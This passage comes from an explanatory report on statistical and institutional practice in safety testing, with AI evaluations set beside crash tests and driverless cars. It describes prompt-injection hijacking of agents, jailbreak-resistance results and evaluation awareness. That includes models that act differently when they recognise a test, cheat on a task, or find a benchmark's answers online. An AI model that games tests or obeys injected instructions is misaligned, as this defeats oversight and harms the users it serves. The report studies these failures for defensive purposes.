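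Predictions also let engineers learn more from a single test. If a model correctly predicts the forces in a drop, in quarter-scale collisions and then in the full-size crash at Old Dalby, engineers have some reason to trust it for collisions they will never stage. LOFT worked in the same way. It tested the computer programs that the safety of commercial plants depended on, because nobody could test the plants themselves.

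The prediction has to be narrow enough to be wrong. If testers predict only that an attack on an AI model will succeed "sometimes," almost any result will fit. A prediction of 5 to 15 successes in 100 attempts would be proved wrong by 40 successes, and testers would learn that they had underestimated the attack. They should also investigate a result of zero, which may mean that the safeguard is strong or that the attack software was broken.

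### A procedure for any safety test

The cases above suggest six steps.

1. State the claim in terms that a result could contradict. "The fuel prevents a fireball when a wing tank tears open and the engines stay whole" is a better claim than "the fuel prevents fireballs". The narrow version also tells everyone that somebody needs to find out how often engines break.
2. Fix the pass criterion, meaning the result that will count as success, and get the people who will use the answer to agree to it. Decide at the same time which departures from the plan would make a result void.
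3. Predict the result, with a range, and give the prediction to someone outside the project. A different team from the one that built the product should write a second prediction if there is money for it.
4. Test the parts before the whole, and practice the hardest part most. The Boeing's remote pilot had made 13 real landings, but had broken off every practice crash approach at 150 feet or higher, where the trouble on the last flight became irreversible.
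5. Measure more than the headline result, including things that nobody expects to happen. A few smoke and heat sensors would have been a tiny part of $11.8 million.
6. Record every departure from the plan, including changes made while setting up. Missing panels and loosened targets belong in the report next to the results.

Changing a pass criterion is sometimes right, for example if the first version rested on a mistake. The change should come before anyone sees the results, and the report should give both the old and new figures. The FAA published its loosened targets, so outsiders can still see what happened.

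### Drawing out what an AI model can do

An AI model's test score depends heavily on how testers run the test, a problem that crash engineers testing steel flasks mostly did not face. Testers may get much better performance through what researchers call elicitation, which means giving the model clearer instructions, better tools, more attempts or some extra training. A test with little elicitation measures the testers' effort as much as the model's ability, and outsiders who spend longer after the release may find abilities that the test missed.

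The US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI later in 2025, measured the size of this effect in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by NIST in January 2025. The institute studied agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hide instructions in a message or file that the agent reads, and the agent may then obey the attacker instead of its user. The testers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, with an agent based on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each trial, they gave the agent an ordinary job and hid an instruction in material it would read while doing the job. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out that instruction.

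The strongest attack already available worked in 11% of trials. The institute's staff then wrote new attacks aimed at the same model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others, and the strongest of these worked in 81%. If passing had required that no more than 20% of attacks succeed, the agent would have passed with the old attacks and failed with the new ones.

The testers also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% by repeating each attack 25 times. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. Some attacks therefore seem to have failed consistently, while others needed only a few more tries.

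A test plan should say how much effort the testers will make. It could require at least as much as a capable attacker might make, such as two people working for a month, or it could have testers continue until extra work adds little. Suppose testers get a model to complete 30 of 100 tasks by the end of the first week, 42 by the end of the second, 46 by the end of the third and 47 by the end of the fourth. If they had stopped after one week, they would have missed more than a third of the tasks they eventually got the model to complete.

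Testers can also keep going until the safeguard breaks, as the BORAX team did, and report how long it took. The UK AI Security Institute did this with the biological misuse safeguards of two models released six months apart (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards and more than 7 hours for the second's. They broke both, so a pass-or-fail test would have given the two models the same result.

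### Choosing the threshold

A threshold should be based on the harm to be avoided. In the earlier example, an AI agent in a benefits office reads documents that families send in. A dishonest applicant could hide text in a payslip telling the agent to approve the case or reveal another family's file. The agency buys a filter meant to catch such instructions.

If a filter misses 5% of attacks and an applicant can upload 25 versions of the payslip, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%, assuming the attempts are independent. To keep that chance at 5%, the filter could miss only about one attack in 500.

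A cheaper option for the agency is to send an applicant's file to a caseworker after three uploads. If the filter misses 1% of attacks, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 3% of the time. The right threshold therefore depends on how many attempts an applicant gets, so the agency should decide that first. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and it would need to change if several applicants shared a trick that worked.

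The agency also needs a limit on false alarms. A filter that rejected every payslip would stop every attack.

Thresholds for dangerous abilities need a margin, because people will keep improving their methods after the test. Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and that outside users have typically raised the testers' score by about 15 tasks within a year. The developer should then act at 35, which leaves time to strengthen the safeguards before anyone reaches 50. If the threshold were 50, a model scoring 49 would pass, although users might soon get it to 64.

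### A one-page plan for testing a safeguard

Here is a plan for the filter in the benefits office. The figures are illustrative.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to let the agent read live applications from September 1. The head of the benefits agency will decide. |
| Claim | The filter stops hidden instructions in uploaded documents from changing what the agent does. |
| Outside the claim | Attacks by staff, and forged documents with no hidden instructions. |
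| Product under test | The exact versions of the model, filter and agent software that the agency will use. |
| Pass criterion | At most 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the filter wrongly stops at most 40 of 2,000 genuine documents. Both must hold. |
| Prediction | Known attacks: 0 to 5 successes in 1,000. New attacks: 5 to 30. Wrongly stopped documents: 10 to 50. The agency's auditor keeps a dated copy. |
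| Parts first | Week 1: test the filter alone, and check that the scoring software recognizes attacks that two people have confirmed by hand. |
| Drawing out weaknesses | Weeks 2 and 3: four testers write new attacks, with full knowledge of how the filter works. |
| Whole system | Week 4: 1,000 of the new attacks, on files the developer has not seen, in a copy of the office system with invented families. |
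| Other measurements | What the agent did after each successful attack, whether the caseworker noticed, delays, and results by language and type of document. |
| Void results | If the developer changes any part during week 4, the week starts again. Attacks that crash the system count as successes until somebody shows otherwise. |
| Departures | One person keeps a dated log of every change, and the log goes into the report. |
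| If it fails | The agent only sorts documents. The developer may submit a new version once, and the testers write new attacks for it. |

The testers think the filter may fail, since most of their range for new attacks lies above the limit of 10. That is a good sign, because if everyone were sure the filter would pass, the agency could skip the test and save the money, or write harder attacks.

The test also needs enough attacks, because a clean result from a small sample proves little. The invented applications should look real, since some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently.

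Publishing the other measurements will be more useful to the developer than publishing only "passed" or "failed". Suppose 14 attacks succeed, and 11 of them come through scanned documents with faint text that the filter could not read. The agency could refuse faint scans, test again and perhaps pass. If the 14 were spread evenly over every type of document, there would be no such easy fix.

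## Working out what a clean result proves

If the document filter for the benefits office stops every attack in its test, the agency can conclude only that the filter's failure rate is probably below some limit, not that it is zero. The agency can calculate that limit from the number of runs if the runs were independent and resembled real use.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want the highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce a clean result. By convention, they choose the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

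(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, a tester can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 1,000, the limit falls to about 0.3%. The 95% means that testers who always calculate the limit this way will set it too low no more than about one time in 20. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

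Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of 1,500 patients had a stroke, the drug could still cause a stroke in one of every 500 people who take it. Among a million users, that would be 2,000 strokes.

Detecting rare failures therefore takes very large tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many clean runs it takes to reduce the chance of passing an unsafe model to 5%. The last column shows how often such a model would get through AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure.

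| True failure rate | Clean runs needed | Chance of a clean result on 520 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Testers can learn a lot about common failures from sets of that size, but very little about rare ones. Suppose a tester thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 requests or 1 in 200. A clean result on 520 requests cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result cuts it only to about 43%.

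The size of the test should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur calculates that a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs 915 clean runs to choose between the first pair of rates. The same regulator would need about 92,000 to choose between rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000.

### Repeated runs

AI testers often run each task several times because a model's answers vary. Suppose the 300 clean runs were 10 repeats of each of 30 tasks. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the tenth repeat adds less information than a new task would.

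Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if repeats of a task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every repeat gives the same result. With m repeats of each task, they divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the equivalent number of independent runs. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 runs count as about 55 independent ones. The limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 3/55, or about 5.5%.

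| How the tester spends 300 runs | Correlation | Independent runs | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, once each | Not relevant | 300 | 1% |
| 150 tasks, twice each | 0.5 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 30 tasks, 10 times each | 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 30 tasks, 10 times each | 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 30 tasks, 10 times each | 0.9 | 33 | 9.1% |

More repeats would hardly help. If repeats of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, even a million of them count as only two independent runs, so 30 tasks can never count as more than 60 independent runs.

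A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items ten times each and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among the repeated judgments. Ten judgments therefore gave only as much information as one to two independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, had 6,750 runs on 225 items. Treating those runs as independent would have made the margins of error more than five times too small.

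Kaur calls the division a first approximation. A fuller calculation, which lets each task have its own failure rate, gives a limit of about 3.4% for the 30 tasks with a correlation of 0.5. The simple method is cautious in this case, but both figures are several times higher than 1%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives another correction, for test questions that come in related groups. It is calculated from the variation in scores, so it doesn't help with a clean result, where every score is the same and the margin of error comes out as zero.

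The 1% limit is still correct if the tester wants to know only how often the system fails on those 30 tasks, because all 300 runs then count. The wider limit applies to other tasks of the same kind, which are usually what a buyer or regulator cares about. NIST made the same distinction in its February 2026 guidance on statistics for AI tests, and warned that evaluators might not say which failure rate they are estimating.

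Tests by human attackers need the same care. If an expert sends a model 100 messages, choosing each one in light of the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. That trial can still be strong evidence if the expert is skilled. Suppose the expert's method breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one campaign fails to break a model, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. That is a larger drop than 520 prepared requests could produce when testing for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

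Testers can estimate the first of those percentages by trying the method on a model they know has the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often the method works on them. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a clean result reflects a safe model or a weak attack. The percentage for safe models is harder to estimate, because testers first need a model they know is safe.

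### Deaths and injuries in driverless cars

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

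The calculation assumes no deaths. If some occur, testers need enough of them to estimate a rate, which requires much longer distances.

| What the cars have to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
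| A rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's includes at least one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 serious crashes, describes one in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. Waymo would need billions of miles to measure its death rate precisely.

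At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. An equally dangerous fleet would have one death or none about a fifth of the time. Waymo reports that it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths.

Injury crashes are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone. The company estimates that human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance in the same areas, so its cars had 82% fewer. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 3 and 58, or 95% fewer.

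These results depend on the estimate for human drivers. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises the injury figure because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, supports the conclusion and reports 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers counted only the 22% of reported crashes that they judged a human driver would have reported to the police. They could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, which do not publish how far their cars drive.

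Whether fewer injuries means fewer deaths depends on whether the same mistakes cause both. The very low number of serious crashes suggests deaths are down too, although a rare fault, such as misreading a particular kind of junction at speed, could kill people without adding much to the injury total. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, but they cannot reveal new kinds.

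AI testers can also count less serious failures that happen more often. A benefits office may never see enough leaks of family files to calculate a leak rate, but it could count how often the agent opens a file it did not need.

### Conditions that differ from real use

A limit from the rule of three applies only to the kind of case the testers tried. Suppose the filter stops all 300 test attacks in typed documents, which gives a limit of 1%. Suppose also that 10% of families send phone photographs, and the filter misses 20% of the attacks in those. If attackers use photographs as often as everyone else, the real failure rate is 2%, twice the limit.

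Waymo's analysis covers city streets, and its cities get little snow, so the results don't show how safe the cars are on icy freeways. The method also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a Waymo not cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo excludes such cases because police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that nobody hit. This keeps the comparison fair, but it misses a kind of harm that may be more common with cars that stop in odd places.

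Kaur compared the requests in two popular AI safety tests with about 9,000 real user messages. The test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This matters if a developer uses the tests to show that ordinary users are safe, but it matters less for tests of deliberate attacks, which are supposed to look unusual. No large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

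The obvious remedy is to draw test cases from real use and keep measuring after release. This costs money and reduces privacy, since the cases may contain people's medical or financial details. Some harm also happens before anyone measures it, so a small, closely watched release is safer than a large one.

### Products that recognize a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that recognized the official laboratory test for exhaust emissions. During that test, a car's wheels turn on rollers while its steering wheel stays almost still. When the software detected signs like these, it turned the pollution controls fully on, and it reduced them in normal driving. The cars passed every time, and repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed their higher emissions on the road.

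Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory emitted many times that limit on the road. The road measurements were less precise because traffic and weather vary, but the cars' software could not distinguish the road tests from normal driving. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen of cheating.

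Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, but AI models can develop evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that they are being tested, without anyone intending it. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

The evidence on what this does to test results is mixed:

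- **OpenAI's agents.** Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what Volkswagen's cars did. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved the results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse.
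- **Claude Mythos 5.2.** Anthropic had a judge model score transcripts of its safety audits, using readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of them, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.
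- **Claude Fable 5.2.** peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the model a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

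The OpenAI and Fable results may not conflict. The line peralice added mentioned that the benchmark measured behavior, which is close to telling the model what the test was for. The models also differ, and peralice tried the line on only one task.

If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate in tests but not elsewhere, even with 300,000 tests instead of 300. Testers can run each task with and without hints that it is a test and report both failure rates. This doubles the number of runs and can reveal only the effects of hints the testers think of.

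The closest equivalent to measuring a car on the road is to compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two. An outside institute usually cannot make this comparison, because the developer holds the records of real use and has privacy obligations to its customers. The institute could instead give the developer its scoring method to apply to those records, then check a sample of the results.

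In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, Cam (2026) proposes removing details of particular tests and monitoring systems from models' training text. Cam considers this technically feasible but acknowledges that the case for it rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument. Removing these details might also leave models less able to help with safety research, and a model with a web browser could still look them up.

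### Test questions that leak

An AI model may have seen a test's questions in its training data, or it may find the answers online during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to a test of web research had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and software sites. It also describes evaluation awareness. In some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers.

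A leak can inflate scores for ability, and it can also make a model look more careful in a safety test, because the model may have learned to refuse the requests in that test. It may still comply when the same requests are slightly reworded or made in another language.

In July 2026, NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps its test data secret. Under the plan (NIST, 2026), organizations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models in a closed environment. NIST then publishes each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. Data providers learn how leading models perform on their own problem, and developers can compare their models with competitors' on questions that none of the models has trained on.

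The program launched with three tests and results from one model, and will accept only a very limited number of additions in its first phase. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first tasks, which involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them tests whether a model is dangerous, but the same arrangement would suit AI safety questions.

Secrecy does not make a test representative. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on the current tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. Secret questions are also harder for outsiders to criticize, so an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key may go uncorrected for longer. An institute could reduce this problem by letting a few outside experts inspect the questions and by publishing each set after retiring it, but it would then have to pay for new questions regularly.

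### When a result expires

Suppose a model passes 300 independent runs, the developer updates it, and the institute reruns 60 of the tasks without a failure. The limit for the new version is 3/60, or 5%. The institute can keep quoting 1% only if it has good reason to think the update did not change the failure rate, and 60 clean runs are weak evidence of that.

The same applies after a repair. If a filter fails on run 200 and the next 100 runs are clean after the developer fixes it, the limit on its failure rate is 3%, because only those 100 runs tested the repaired filter. A tester who reports "one failure in 300, since fixed" makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

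Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software, as is common in car safety research. The company says that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. But a total can hide a bad update. If the last 10 million of Waymo's miles had come from a version that crashed as often as human drivers, the reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Waymo also assesses every new version separately before release. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so a version that bad should show up in the injury figures within a week or two if somebody looks at its figures separately, though no company could check deaths that way.

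Developers update AI models too often for anyone to repeat every test each time. An institute could decide in advance how much testing to repeat after each kind of change.

| What changed | What the old result still shows | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, including through extra training | Little about the new version | The whole test, with some new tasks |
| A filter, the standing instructions or the available tools | How the model behaves where the changed part plays no role | Every test that involves the changed part, and a sample of the others |
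| Nothing in the product, but new kinds of users or attacks | How it handled the old ones | New tasks based on the new uses or attacks |

If each run costs £20 in computing and staff time, 300 runs cost £6,000. If the model changes every month and the runs are repeated each time, supporting one claim about one kind of failure costs £72,000 a year. An institute with many models to test would have to choose which claims to keep up to date and mark the rest as expired.

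Every result should also have an expiry date, even if the product stays the same. Kalra and Paddock recommended that regulators review their rules for driverless cars on a schedule as new evidence arrives. They also pointed out that the standard for comparison changes. American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers in 1994 would have been about 60% more deadly than they were by 2013. For an AI model, six months may be a sensible limit, with a shorter one for hacking tests because attackers' methods improve quickly.

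## Publishing results, including failures

Outsiders can use a test result only if somebody publishes it. Researchers who studied past demonstrations disagree about whether sponsors need to do much to get results published.

### Whether news travels by itself

RAND's 1976 study of 24 projects found no serious problems in informing potential users of results. But four decades later, Hart recommended that federal energy projects give information sharing a higher priority and include it in the criteria that officials use to evaluate them. Nemet and colleagues also urged policymakers to spread the knowledge widely. Hart did not recommend making disclosure a condition of payment, but a sponsor could easily write that into a contract.

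Both sides may be right, because they had different information in mind. RAND wanted to know why technologies spread, so what mattered was the news that something worked and saved money. Plenty of people will pass that on, because the manufacturer wants a second sale, the first customer is proud of the purchase, and managers from other towns can come and watch the garbage truck.

People have less reason to pass on a failure than a success. The owner would rather forget it, and the engineers who understand it move to other jobs. For example, buyers knew that the Freeport desalination plant kept shutting down, but many apparently did not know that engineers were still developing the process.

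Word of a safety margin spreads even less readily, because a margin produces no visible event. People who watched a train hit the British fuel flask saw that the flask survived, but not how close its lid had come to leaking in the earlier drop test, which a regulator would need to know to compare two flasks. RAND's finding therefore offers little reassurance about safety testbeds, whose most useful results are often failures and margins.

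### The British carbon capture competitions

Between 2007 and 2015 the British government twice offered £1 billion toward the country's first large carbon capture plant at a power station, then withdrew the offer both times. Nobody built a plant, but the government published much of the detailed engineering work it had paid the finalists to do.

| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
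| Finalists | Kingsnorth in Kent, Longannet in Fife | White Rose in Yorkshire, Peterhead in Aberdeenshire |
| End | October 2011, when the government and the Longannet group could not agree on a deal | November 2015, when the government withdrew the money |
| Published | Engineering studies for both sites, with cost estimates, risks and lessons learned | A series of reports on the plants, pipelines and undersea stores |
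| Held back | Commercially sensitive details, such as suppliers' designs and prices | The same kinds of detail |
| Later use | Shell planned to use Longannet's storage site, the Goldeneye gas field, for Peterhead | White Rose's storage site, Endurance, became the basis of a project that reached financial close in December 2024 |

Most cancelled projects achieve less than this, although it is hard to say how much the published reports contributed. Shell worked on both Scottish projects. National Grid worked on Longannet and White Rose, and was an early member of the partnership that later took on Endurance. Those companies would have kept much of what they learned even if the government had published nothing.

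Publication matters more to newcomers. Pale Blue Dot Energy, the small company that began the Acorn storage project in Scotland, had not been a finalist in either competition, but it could read what Shell had learned about Goldeneye.

The reports are of limited use for safety because they describe plants that nobody built, so their figures for leaks and breakdowns are predictions. A sponsor that wants measured figures has to keep a plant running long enough to collect them.

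### Why firms resist, and what can be done

A firm that publishes its results helps competitors who paid nothing toward the work. It may also expose a supplier's secrets, give an injured customer's lawyer evidence, or weaken its position in the next negotiation. Hart thinks sharing is still worthwhile because it helps technology spread faster and improves competition.

Agencies often go along with the secrecy. The US Department of Energy received more than 100 comments when it asked for advice on its hydrogen program but released none of them, so Bergman and colleagues had to get them through a freedom of information request. They knew of only two applicants, out of 79, that had published their preliminary proposals, and heard that some teams were keeping information from their own members. They argue that disclosure should be the default, and that the agency or the applicant should have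 to justify anything kept secret.

A sponsor can answer most of these fears without giving up on publication, though each answer costs readers something.

| What the firm fears | What the sponsor can offer | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals will copy the work | A delay before publication | Up-to-date information |
| Customers will blame the firm for its faults | Pooled results from several firms, without names | The ability to choose between products |
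| Suppliers' secrets will leak | The method and a summary, with the details open to an outside reviewer | The ability to check everything themselves |

Pooling can also make the evidence stronger. Suppose five companies each run a similar pump for 2,000 hours without a leak. By the rule of three, each company can conclude that leaks happen less than about once in 670 hours. Together they have 10,000 hours without a leak, which lowers the limit to about once in 3,300 hours, provided the pumps and their working conditions are alike. American aviation has long pooled reports of near misses. Pilots send them to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database.

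Long delays in publishing results suit power plants better than AI. A rival needs years to design a plant, so a two-year-old report is still useful to engineers. AI models change much faster, so a delay of a few weeks, long enough for the developer to fix a fault, makes more sense.

Whatever the publication terms, the sponsor should settle them before the test starts, because a firm that does not yet know its results has less reason to fight over the wording.

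### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute publishes a lot about how to test AI models and much less about how particular closed models performed. Besides its testing software, Inspect, it has released an Engineering Playbook, which it showed to other countries at a July meeting in Seoul, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The international network of institutes had just completed its first guidance on best practice. In October the institute added technical guidance on gaps that appear when developers train and evaluate leading models, according to Daws's *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026).

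Its trends report pools results. The report shows that a later model's biological safeguards took far longer to break than an earlier one's, which is good evidence that safeguards can improve. But a hospital choosing a supplier would need results for the products on offer.

The institute does publish findings about named models, such as its comparison of the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of closed models. Both are Chinese open-weight models, which the institute can test without their developers' help. A reader who saw only the published results could conclude that Chinese models have most of the faults. They may have more, but the same pattern would appear even if they didn't, because the institute needs American companies' cooperation.

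### The American center since June 2026

The American center used to publish more about individual products. Its first results, in 2024, included successful attacks on an Anthropic model. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026.

The Commerce Department deleted a web page about its new testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In a May story, published by ARY News as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Reuters found no explanation for the deletion. On June 9 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the president's new order on AI and cybersecurity. The center would keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government, according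 to the report. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman did not address the instruction directly and said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

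The center still published some results. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cites a July evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by the American and British institutes. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations (Khanna, 2026). Khanna objected specifically that the center had stopped publishing its findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

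Part of the center's silence may be due to its small staff and lack of a leader, which would reduce publishing even if nobody had told it to stop. ABC News, carrying the Associated Press story, reported that the center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director was out within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months.

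Senator Ted Budd, whose party controls the White House, asked officials in June to let the center publish as much of its research as possible. He accepts that the NSA has an important role and that foreign governments may try to steal or sabotage American technology (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). But he argues that open findings help later researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek's security flaws helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He wants the NSA and the center to work together. The NSA could keep its classified tests while the center continues to tell businesses what they need to know.

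### The framework that nobody outside has read

The White House has not published any of its voluntary framework for reviewing new models. According to Axios, the president's order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered models but not the framework. A White House official said in early August that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials nevertheless told companies they planned a public event to promote the framework.

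Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that even the companies that took part were essentially relying on memory, and that the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. On September 10, CBS News found that the framework's text was still hidden.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often opposes the Trump administration in court, had by then sued for the framework. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argues that the government is deciding which products companies may release, and which customers get them early, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The government sent 132 pages in September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, received a copy and wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*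 (2026) that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

The two sides then reached an agreement, but the government still declined to produce the main documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what officials withheld on October 30.

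| Records | Pages | Grounds for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential advice within government |
| A May draft of the executive order, which the government cites on its legal authority | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

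Officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that they could not separate out any part for release. By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

The reasons for secrecy are stronger for some of the records than for others. The messages name companies' customers, and a list of the firms that hold a powerful hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal it. But the government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without naming any of them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST write and publish such criteria, based on what a partner does.

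The secrecy of the seven-page framework is the hardest to defend. Several companies have already reviewed it, and an attacker would gain little from reading about its expected subjects, which include confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. If it also contains the classified threshold, officials could black out that passage. The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless somebody classified the document between the two.

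Secrecy may also keep out firms that got no briefing, a worry Semafor found in the industry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worry the government may be deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published.

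### What has to stay secret

Only some parts of a test would help an attacker if published, but in most arguments about secrecy, people assume that an agency must either publish or hide the whole test.

| Part of the test | Keep secret | Publish |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The wording of an attack that still works | The type of attack, how many people worked on it and for how long |
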